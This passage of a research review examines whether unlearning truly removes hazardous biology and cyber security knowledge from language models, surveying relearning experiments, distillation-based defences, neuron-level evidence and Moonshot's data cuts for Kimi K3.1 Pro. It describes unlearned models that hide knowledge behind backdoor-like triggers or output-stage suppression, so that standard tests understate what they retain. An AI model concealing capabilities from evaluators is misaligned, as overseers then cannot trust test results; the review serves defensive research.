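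The repair stage needed a safeguard. At first, Cheng and colleagues used a standard technique that removes from each repair step any component that would change the average loss on the forgotten images. The average stayed the same, but the classifier began to recognise about 19% of the aquarium fish again. Suppose four forgotten images each have a loss of 10. If repair lowers one loss to 0 and raises the others to 13.3, the average is still 10, but the classifier recognises one image in four.

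They therefore added a penalty on changes in the spread of the losses. It sorts the losses before repair, $a_1 \le \dots \le a_N$, and after it, $b_1 \le \dots \le b_N$, and measures the distance between the two lists:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

In the example with four images, this is about 5.8, even though the average hasn't changed. With the penalty, recognition of aquarium fish stayed at zero, but accuracy on new images of other fish was lower, at 78% compared with 87% without the penalty. A developer who monitors only the average loss on hazardous text during repair could repeat the mistake in the first version.

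A classifier retrained without any aquarium fish still recognised 38% of them as fish, because they look like other fish. The repaired classifier, which recognised 19%, may therefore have relearned what fish in general look like rather than recovered the removed capability. The harm from early protection also looks minor by this comparison, since 7% is far below 38% too.

Zero accuracy is therefore strange for a model that can recognise other fish. The classifier probably has to treat aquarium fish as a special case to avoid ever calling one a fish, which is closer to suppression than to removal. The repair also kept accuracy on the forgotten images low throughout, so its success doesn't show what would happen if someone later trained the classifier without that constraint. A hospital adapting a downloaded model, for example, couldn't apply the constraint because it wouldn't have the forget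 set.

### Deleting neurons and retraining

An older approach tries to delete the parts of the network that represent a concept. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the models' neurons, the units whose activations make up their internal signals, by how selectively each responded to place names. Then they pruned the top half, setting those neurons' weights to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

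In one model, the score for labelling names of all kinds, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.94 to 0.03 when Lo and colleagues removed neurons, and recovered to 0.93 after retraining. Place names then activated some of the remaining neurons, often ones that had already responded to something similar. One neuron that had originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" after retraining, and at one stage to "Damascus".

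The retraining text contained place names, so this is relearning. The experiment shows that a network can rebuild a concept elsewhere after the parts that carry it are deleted, but it doesn't show that retraining on harmless data would be enough to cause this. The method also may not always have found the right neurons. In a second model, removing the neurons ranked highest for place names lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.39, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22. The selected neurons seem to have mattered less to the task than randomly chosen ones.

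Deleting part of a network doesn't stop the model from relearning a concept if the repair data teaches it, so what the repair trains the model to do matters as much as what the edit deleted.

### Damaging the whole network on purpose

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start from that point. Their method damages the model far more than Sondej and Yang would allow, but then repairs it by training it to imitate an unlearned model.

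They first showed how little a model's behaviour reveals about its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. This is a better result than any real unlearning method could be expected to achieve, because the model being copied had never learned Korean. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, which showed that its weights still held knowledge of Korean that didn't appear in its outputs.

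A new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher, is known as distillation. It transfers what the teacher does, but not necessarily abilities the teacher has and doesn't use.

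Starting from random weights means paying for most of the training again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a compromise called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. An ordinary unlearning method first produces a suppressed model with weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$. They keep this model as the teacher and damage a copy of it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

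Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the copy starts from scratch. The damaged copy then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skills or completes one pass through the training text.

This repair need not restore the removed knowledge, for two reasons. First, UNDO degrades the stored knowledge along with everything else, so reversing the unlearning edit would no longer fully restore it. In ordinary repair, the old knowledge may still be intact in the weights, and a small change can be enough to make it usable again. Second, the copy is trained to match a model that behaves as if it lacks the knowledge, so when the training text includes Korean, the copy learns to handle it badly.

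Neither a perfect teacher nor damaged weights seems to be enough on its own. The bilingual model had a perfect teacher, but its weights were undamaged and it kept its Korean. Siddiqui and colleagues damaged image classifiers with noise and then repaired them in the ordinary way, and some of the forgotten material still came back.

The teacher's outputs also have to be free of the knowledge. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible. The model distilled from the RMU teacher also relearned those skills more easily. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the initial unlearning is weak.

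### What the tests of UNDO found

Lee and colleagues tested UNDO by retraining the repaired models on the removed material. This measures relearning rather than recovery, but a model that needs to be taught Korean as if for the first time probably has little Korean left for harmless training to recover.

They expressed the result as a share:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

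Each $P$ is one model's performance on the removed skill after retraining. The three models are the UNDO model, one that was only unlearned, and one trained from scratch on filtered data. If, after retraining, the model that was only unlearned solves 80% of multiplication problems, the one trained on filtered data solves 40%, and the UNDO model solves 60%, the robustness is 50%.

More damage made the removal more robust. For Korean, discarding a fifth of each weight helped noticeably, but for multiplication and division it took more than half. That may be because multiplication has more in common with addition than Korean has with English, though the two experiments also used different models. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computing and labels on only 0.01% of the original training text.

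These results show that damaging a model doesn't always make unlearning reversible. UNDO damages the model far more than 0.1% and then repairs it, and the unlearning lasts better than before. Sondej and Yang's finding may hold only for edits that leave the stored knowledge largely intact but disturb the general representations needed to use it, so that repairing those representations restores the capability. A developer could avoid this by making an edit precise enough to need no repair, or by damaging the model so broadly that the old knowledge is lost. Keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separable module from the start would avoid the problem altogether.

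UNDO did less well on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that Lee and colleagues hadn't trained themselves. It made unlearning harder to reverse for both biology and cyber security, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and retained skills. The MMLU scores after repair show that stronger damage wasn't feasible.

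| Share of each weight discarded | MMLU after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55 |
| 25% | 49 |
| 35% | 37 |
| 60% | 25 |

Discarding 60% worked well in the small experimental models. In Gemma, the same cut left the model scoring no better than chance, and training it on the teacher's outputs didn't restore its performance.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. At the 60% setting, their small models had needed text equal to about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma, they had enough computing for only 0.015%, and they didn't have the original data. They expect a company repairing its own model to do much better. That is reasonable, but these experiments didn't test it. Someone who has only downloaded a model is more likely to be in the same position as Lee and colleagues, with enough computing to damage the model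 thoroughly but not enough to repair it.

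## Evidence from inside the models

Most of the evidence so far comes from the answers that models write or choose, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku simple questions with two options, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. The weights were the same both times, so the model still had the knowledge it needed.

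A model that scores 25% on WMDP after unlearning might still have the knowledge. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten something when the forgetting doesn't last. Researchers can look for the knowledge more directly by examining the probabilities, activations and neurons behind a model's answers. They can also check whether harmless and dangerous skills use the same parts of the model, which might explain why repairing the harmless skills restores the dangerous ones.

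### Scoring the answers instead of the letters

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public checkpoints unlearned on WMDP's cyber security material, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* concludes that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

Part of the evidence comes from measuring the probability a model assigns to the text of each answer instead of to the letters A to D. Suppose an unlearned model assigns each letter a probability of about 25% but assigns the text of the correct answer ten times the probability of any other answer. It would score near chance on the usual multiple-choice test, which compares only the letters, even though its probabilities still separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

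According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Guessing would put the correct answer first on a quarter of them.

Some of the difference may not come from hazardous knowledge. A model never trained on text about hacking would also rank some correct answers first, because it could rule out implausible options or because the correct answer reads more naturally. Questions that can be answered this way are probably overrepresented here, since the comparison covers only questions that the original model got right. The score of a model trained on filtered data would show how much of the difference to discount. The result also doesn't show that the other nine models had lost the knowledge, because unlearning can lower the probability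 of an answer's wording without removing the underlying knowledge.

Feng and colleagues' retrained models showed the opposite pattern, regaining more accuracy when scored by answer letter than by answer wording. The two results are compatible, because retraining may restore the tendency to choose the right letter before it restores the wording. Neither scoring method is always stricter, so evaluators need both.

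### Two ways to hide an answer

Shone and Dunlap also looked at how the unlearned models produced wrong answers. In some of them, text about cyber security disturbs the model's internal computation. They compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. 新智元 reports that the models that looked most successful on the letter test had this kind of disturbance. RMU's formula is designed to cause a similar disturbance only on hazardous text.

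In other models, the correct answer seems to form partway through the computation, and its probability then drops near the output. 新智元 reports this pattern for several methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. For these checkpoints, at least, Yoon, Jun and No's label "suppression" fits gradient ascent and NPO better than Ren and colleagues' label "removal".

When Shone and Dunlap intervened inside some of the models, several suppressed answers ranked first again. They did no further training, so the models can't have learned the answers from new data. But in the LessWrong author's similar test, many of the newly correct choices came without a sound explanation, so recovering an answer isn't the same as regaining a usable capability.

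Leftover knowledge makes recovery possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary repair will cause it. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, training the edited models on related text restored knowledge that must have been there all along, but training them on Wikipedia text did not.

In the school-mathematics study, plain RMU regained much more of the lost score than plain NPO, the reverse of what their types of hiding suggest. If only hazardous text triggers RMU's disturbance, repair with harmless text from distant subjects should leave it alone. NPO's suppression near the output might be easier to disturb, because everything the model writes passes through the same final stages. Perhaps RMU's trigger depends on a precise match between the input and the edited weights, so that even small, unrelated changes spoil it. A better test of whether the type of hiding predicts which repairs are risky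 would be to repair many of the 23 checkpoints with the same harmless data and compare the two groups, rather than rely on two checkpoints from another study.

### Stored facts and how the model retrieves them

Two years earlier, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They start from a common account of language models in which some weights store facts and other parts of the computation determine which of those facts reach the output. Unlearning could change the stored facts, their retrieval, or both.

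They made two open models unlearn well-known concepts, using the models' original training text or a close replica of it. They then returned either the storage or the retrieval to its original state and measured how much of the original behaviour came back:

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

KRS stands for knowledge recovery score. Each $D$ is the average squared difference between a model's next-token scores and the original model's, on questions about the concept. If $D$ is 2 after unlearning and 0.2 after restoration, the KRS is 0.9.

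Restoring the stored facts had almost no effect, with every score below 0.001. Restoring the retrieval raised the score to a peak above 0.9. This high score is stronger evidence that the stored facts were intact, because the model came close to its original output with those facts exactly as unlearning had left them. The near-zero scores alone wouldn't show this, because if unlearning had damaged both storage and retrieval, restoring only the storage would still leave the model unable to retrieve the facts.

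This evidence is not conclusive. The restored retrieval signals came from the original model while it processed the same questions, so they may have carried part of the answer. The score measures similarity to the original model's output, in phrasing as well as facts. Hong and colleagues restored only a limited part of the network at a time, so they could have missed a change to storage that was spread thinly across the whole model. Still, the results make it hard to argue that these methods erased the concepts.

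If unlearning mostly changes retrieval, it should also affect other knowledge that the model retrieves in the same way. Hong and colleagues tested this with four unlearning methods. As answers about the target concept moved away from the original model's wording, so did answers to unrelated questions. The researchers interpret this as damage to the model's other abilities. However, their measure counts overlapping words, so a correct answer in different words also registers as a change. The side effects were broad, but this measure can't establish how harmful they were.

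This suggests that repairing a model by training it on unrelated questions might return the shared retrieval process to its earlier state, which would let the model retrieve the removed facts too. Hong and colleagues didn't repair their models, so this is an inference. It fits the TOFU results, where training a model to name other authors brought back the forgotten names.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that splits part of a model's weights into features that people can interpret, finds the ones associated with a concept and removes them. In the best cases, accuracy on the target concept fell to 7.7%, and specificity improved by 31% and robustness by 38% compared with leading erasure methods. Higher specificity means less damage to the model's other knowledge, so a developer would have less to repair. Greater robustness suggests that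 less of the concept was left to recover.

### Dominant and minor directions

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, looks at the activations as a whole. An activation vector can have thousands of numbers, but most of the variation between passages lies along a few directions, which the paper calls dominant components. The many remaining directions, or minor components, each account for very little of the variation. CIR, Sondej and Yang's selective method, already removes dominant directions from its weight updates, and the newer paper tries to explain why this helps.

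The researchers found these directions from the original model's activations on the forget set. They then followed the activations along each direction through unlearning and retraining:

$$R_k = \frac{(h_{\text{unlearned}} - h_{\text{retrained}})\cdot v_k}{(h_{\text{unlearned}} - h_{\text{original}})\cdot v_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is one of the directions and each $h$ is the activation vector at one stage. If the activation along $v_k$ is 10 originally, 2 after unlearning and 9.6 after retraining, then $R_k = 0.95$, meaning that retraining has reversed 95% of the change.

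Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Retraining reversed much less of the change along the minor directions. The same pattern appeared with several unlearning losses.

A linear approximation to training predicts both results. Directions with more variation produce larger training steps, during unlearning and again during retraining. After $T$ steps of retraining, the predicted share of the change that it reverses is

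$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along direction $k$ and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 3% of the change along the second. Reaching 95% on the second would take 100 times as many steps.

Fazel and colleagues' theory of knowledge graphs implies something similar, since an edit in their model lasts longest along directions that barely affect the facts in the repair data. If harmless text depends on the same dominant directions, the new result may also explain why damage and reversibility occurred together in Sondej and Yang's runs.

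The formula assumes that the later training text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget text. This is reasonable in the paper's experiments, which use Deeb and Roger's test, but the harmless text used in ordinary repair may differ. Repair on almost any text should reverse the unlearning if the dominant directions mostly reflect ordinary features of English sentences. But if they mostly reflect what hacking texts have in common, repair on cookery or history should leave much of the unlearning in place. Sondej and Yang's comparison of the Paris and Madrid sentences suggests the first possibility, but the paper's own experiments don't distinguish between the two.

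### A defence that avoids the dominant directions

The paper's defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. CIR removes them from the weight update after computing the loss, so a developer can use both. With MCU, RMU's forget loss compares only what is left of the activations with the random target.

The table gives the results for the cybersecurity questions as percentages. MLP Breaking is an unlearning loss from Sondej and Yang that makes some activations on hazardous text as unrelated as possible to their original values. The original model scored 57.6 on these questions and 65.1 on MMLU. The third column uses the formula for the share of the gap recovered.

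| Method | Cyber security, before and after retraining | Share of gap recovered | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 90% | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 87% | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 76% | 64.1 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 45% | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 94% | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 82% | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 45% | 65.0 |
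| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 18% | 64.7 |

MCU alone lowers the score after retraining only slightly, by 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 for MLP Breaking. Combined with CIR, it lowers the score by a further 7.2 and 5.6 points, and the MMLU score stays close to its original level. In biology, the model with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU scored 26.4% after retraining, little better than guessing, compared with 29.7% without MCU.

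The share of the gap overstates the improvement in the last row. During retraining, the score rises by 17 points without MCU and by 5.7 points with it. But half of that difference arises because the model without MCU starts at 20.2%. It can rise to 25%, the level of guessing, just by no longer avoiding the right answers. The scores after retraining, 37.2% without MCU and 31.6% with it, are a fairer comparison.

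Even those scores may come from tests with few questions. If the tests after retraining were as small as Sondej and Yang's, one question would be worth three or four points, and no single comparison would be convincing. The consistency of the results is better evidence than the size of any one gain. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after retraining in all three subjects for both unlearning losses, and it also reduced the rise in accuracy during retraining in models from two other families.

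The researchers also tested whether the dominant directions in particular cause the reversals. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, they removed the same number of less dominant or random directions instead. Cyber security accuracy after retraining was 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as the 37.2% without MCU. Removing the dominant directions lowered it to 31.6%. Because only the choice of directions changed, this is much stronger evidence for a causal role than the earlier measurements of change and reversal.

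The MMLU scores fit less well with the idea that hazardous and harmless skills overlap in the dominant directions. If they did, keeping the unlearning loss away from those directions should have spared the harmless skills. Adding MCU to plain RMU raised MMLU slightly in the biology runs but lowered it from 52.8 to 49.3 in the cyber security runs. One reason for the drop may be that weight changes can still affect the dominant directions even when the loss ignores them. CIR, which cleans the weight updates themselves, raised MMLU in both sets of runs.

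### When skills share neurons

Some researchers look for entanglement in individual neurons. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that helps a model write "John" in answer to two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling this neuron to remove knowledge of the tool could therefore also affect the answer about the Gospel.

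The effect would probably be small. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and the neurons that support a fact generally represent concepts related to it. 新智元 reports that when Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, so it evidently still had some of the related concepts. Harmless facts need such concepts too, so an edit meant to spare those facts would have to leave the concepts in place.

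Finding that two subjects use the same neurons isn't enough to show that they depend on each other. Researchers disagree about how few neurons a model uses. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse and easy to characterise. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons, which is about twenty times the number the smallest needs. If two unrelated tokens each used a random 21.5%, they would share about a fifth of their neurons by chance. A 20% overlap between virology and ordinary biology would therefore not be evidence of a link unless the study also found a smaller overlap between virology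 and an unrelated subject, such as football.

Even an overlap well above chance may not reflect shared knowledge. Two biology texts may activate the same neurons because both are written in formal English, and those neurons may have little to do with the facts in either. To find out whether the shared neurons matter, researchers have to change them and measure the effect on each skill.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports such a test, which found that the neurons most important for safe behaviour overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, while the neurons for reasoning were distinct. Activating the shared neurons in the way that suits helpfulness made the model less safe, and activating them in the way that suits safety made it less helpful. Improving one ability therefore harmed the other. By contrast, to bring back a removed capability, repair after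 unlearning would have to improve it together with a harmless skill.

A direct test for repair would keep the shared parts fixed while training restores the harmless skills. If the dangerous knowledge returned only when repair could change those parts, the sharing would be a cause of the recovery. In the closest result so far, Li, Xiong and colleagues made erasure in image generators last better by keeping it out of the parts where later customisation tends to undo it.

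## Biology and cyber security: how far dangerous and ordinary skills overlap

If repair restores a dangerous capability because that capability overlaps with harmless ones, the risk should increase with the overlap. In biology, developers mostly want to remove specialised knowledge, and the difficulty is deciding which facts are dangerous. In cyber security, much of the danger comes from the ability to find and exploit software flaws, which relies on the same understanding of code that any programmer needs.

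### Where WMDP draws the line in biology

Li and colleagues sorted biological knowledge into three levels when they designed WMDP. The lowest level is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which is harmless and which a model should keep. The most dangerous level is instructions for making a weapon, which a public test can't include. The middle level is expert knowledge, such as advanced virology, that someone would need before they could use those instructions. WMDP tests the middle level, in the hope that a model without this knowledge can't help with the most dangerous level either.

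The biology questions cover six topics: dual-use virology, viral vector research, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, bioweapons and bioterrorism, and "expanding access" (who can obtain pathogens). Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because removing it from models would hurt the people who work to prevent harm.

Viral vectors are viruses that researchers have altered to carry genes into cells, and gene therapy depends on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but judge that detailed information about viral vectors would be of little use to the general public and could do harm. The topic accounts for 228 of the 1,273 biology questions, or 18%. A model that scores no better than guessing across the whole test has therefore probably also lost knowledge that a gene-therapy researcher would want.

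Overlap between the levels can also help the developer. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU, so the edit affected the more dangerous material too. This is encouraging, but the withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones and the forget set may have covered them just as well, so it isn't clear that the forgetting spread from one level to the next.

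### Which neighbouring subjects lost accuracy

In Zephyr-7B, RMU did most of its collateral damage in virology and computer security. Li and colleagues also applied it to two larger open models, with these results on MMLU, in percent:

| MMLU subject | Yi-34B, before and after RMU | Mixtral-8x7B, before and after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College biology | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
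| Computer security | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All subjects | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores fell again in the same two subjects, while college biology lost at most five points. College computer science has only 100 questions, so its changes could be due to chance. Mixtral kept more of its virology and computer security knowledge than Yi did, but it also kept slightly more of the hazardous knowledge, scoring 34.0% on WMDP biology after unlearning compared with Yi's 30.7%. This would be expected if the harmless and hazardous parts of a subject are hard to separate, but two models are too few to show that they are.

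This concentrated damage partly reflects how selective RMU is. Li and colleagues tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B, and the model lost 14 to 22 points in college biology and 12 to 15 in virology, while its biology hazard score stayed at 43.8% or higher. RMU spared most of biology and did its damage where dangerous and ordinary skills overlap most. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove physics, chosen because it is fairly separate from the rest of MMLU. Physics scores fell a lot, but scores in mathematics, the most closely related subject, changed little.

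This pattern makes repair harder, because the skills that most need restoring are the ones whose training text is most likely to interfere with the unlearning. Li and colleagues admit that they can't use their general retain text to specify exactly which virology the model should keep. They also published retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, hoping that later methods could make better use of them.

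The model may also still have its virology knowledge but score lower because ordinary virology questions resemble hazardous text closely enough to trigger RMU's disturbance of the activations. Repairing virology would then mean training the model so that fewer questions trigger the disturbance, and there is no obvious way to limit that change to harmless questions.

### Why chemistry was left alone

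WMDP also has 408 chemistry questions, but Li and colleagues used them only to measure hazard. They weren't sure that removing this knowledge would reduce the danger enough to justify the harm to the model's general abilities. Questions on a single chemical topic, such as synthesis, can range from harmless to very dangerous, so the question writers had to stay near the boundary. The largest category is general knowledge, with 127 questions (31%). If almost a third of a hazard test covers the basic science of the materials, a model that fails the test will probably be bad at chemistry in general.

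After RMU removed biology and cyber security knowledge, the chemistry hazard score was unchanged in Zephyr-7B, half a point lower in Mixtral and about three points lower in Yi. Separating one field from another therefore seems much easier than dividing a single field into safe and dangerous parts. But a shared edit can link two fields. Dang and colleagues found that harmless text from either field restored removed knowledge in the other.

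### Facts that share a passage

A scientific article can contain a dangerous fact and a harmless one in the same paragraph. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether this makes unlearning harder. They taught language models facts about invented people and varied only how the training text presented them, sometimes giving one fact per text and sometimes combining several in a paragraph. They then tried to remove some of the facts and keep the rest.

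As unlearning gets stronger, a model loses more of both the unwanted facts and the wanted ones. Wu and colleagues plotted how much wanted knowledge remained against how much unwanted knowledge remained, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 would mean that the model lost all the unwanted facts before it lost any wanted ones. An area of 0.5 means that it loses both at the same rate, so the unlearning isn't selective.

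When the models had learned each fact from its own text, the area was generally around 0.6 or above, which is better than 0.5 but not very precise. When the facts had shared paragraphs, it was close to 0.5 for all but one combination of model, data and method. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph made unlearning substantially more effective. Forgetting whole paragraphs did too, because the facts to keep and the facts to forget were then in separate paragraphs.

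Wu and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such paragraphs ties all the facts about a person to that person's name, so an edit that weakens one fact weakens the others too. Fazel and colleagues described the same problem in knowledge graphs, where every fact about Paris depends on one list of numbers. The pattern was the same when Wu and colleagues added a retain term, which trains the model on the facts they wanted to keep.

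They also varied how many different wordings of each fact the models saw. Facts that the models had seen in several wordings were harder to remove if unwanted and survived better if wanted. This may make it easier to remove specialised hazardous knowledge while keeping basic biology, which many textbooks explain in their own ways, because the hazardous knowledge appears in far fewer places. But the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous knowledge is also specialised and appears in many of the same articles.

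These were invented facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays show that such facts can behave unusually. Wu and colleagues also didn't repair their models afterwards. Still, if two facts are so closely tied that they weaken together, it would be surprising if training could restore only one.

### Facts and skills in cyber security

Some knowledge about hacking, such as what a particular security tool does, is as factual as anything in biology, and a developer can try to remove it. Finding a new flaw is different because no document contains the answer. A programmer who tests whether a program handles unexpected input does much the same work as an attacker looking for input that breaks it.

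WMDP mixes dangerous and ordinary skills. Li and colleagues place about 62% of its cyber security questions in the stage of an attack where someone looks for weaknesses and prepares to use them. Many of these questions require the model to interpret code or network data as well as recall facts. A model could therefore do worse on them because it has lost facts about hacking or because it has become worse at reading code. The falling scores in MMLU computer security fit either explanation, though scores in college computer science held up well enough to suggest that the models kept their general grasp of computing.

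A model that scores 28% on WMDP after unlearning may be useless to an attacker, or it may still program well and have lost only some terminology.

Barez and colleagues argue that a piece of knowledge can be fairly localised in a model, whereas a capability comes from many pieces working together and is spread more widely. After unlearning, a model might still work out how to exploit a security flaw from basic programming concepts that nobody would think to remove. They also warn that a coding assistant that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes.

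Anthropic's account of its own model supports this view. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, the company said it had not explicitly trained the model for this. It said the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. But this explanation doesn't come from a controlled experiment. To find out how much security material contributed, Anthropic would have had to train a second version without any.

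### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did make a comparison of this kind. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026 with freely downloadable weights, is Kimi K3 with much more training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company made cuts to both the text the model learned from and the tasks it practised on, but kept general coding in both.

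Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and gave both versions its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new training raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts took away 9.5 of those points, or about 17% of the gain:

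$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

The effect looks larger when measured by failures, since the share of tasks the model fails doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

The model probably became better at hacking mainly because it became better at programming, planning and using software tools. If so, removing facts about hacking can only partly reduce the skill, and a developer who wanted to reduce it further would have to damage abilities that ordinary users pay for.

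That may overstate the role of general skill, for two reasons. First, a filter rarely catches everything, so some security material may have stayed in the training data. Second, Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model is built on the same base as K3 and that Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking was presumably still in the weights. Better general skills may have allowed the new model to use that knowledge. If so, a model that had never read about hacking would score below 81%.

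Moonshot gives more weight to the data. Maier reports that the company saw the hacking ability rise during training and traced it to security content in the general training text and security tasks in the practice exercises. If those had been the main causes, removing both should have prevented most of the rise, unless the filter missed a lot.

A model's hacking skill doesn't necessarily keep pace with its general ability. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models at attacking software. The finding comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned partly by imitating other models' outputs, which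 could pass on general abilities better than hacking skill. If this hypothesis is right, two models could write equally good code and still differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at attacking software than K3 was, despite the cuts. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's strongest model, though, and the institute concludes that open models still trail the best closed ones by roughly the four to seven months it estimated in July. The cuts may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

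### Why this isn't a test of repair

Moonshot trained two versions on different data and compared them. It never removed a capability, so these results don't show whether repair would bring one back. To test that, it would have to take the version that solves 90.5% of the tasks, unlearn the hacking ability, restore the damaged coding skills with harmless text and run the hacking test again.

The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a useful rough control in such an experiment, because it scores 81% even though Moonshot removed the security material from its training. If unlearning lowered the score from 90.5% to 30% and repair on ordinary programming brought it back to 80%, general programming skill might account for the whole rise, even though the recovery would look nearly complete. Recovery would be clear only if the repaired model scored higher than the control.

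The distinction between recovery and new learning therefore matters less for a skill like hacking. School mathematics can't teach a model virology, but ordinary code can teach it things that are useful for hacking, even if the code never mentions hacking. Someone defending a network won't care whether the model recovered the skill or learned it anew. A developer will, because a better unlearning method could prevent recovery but couldn't stop a model from applying general programming skills to an attack.

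### What is known from released models

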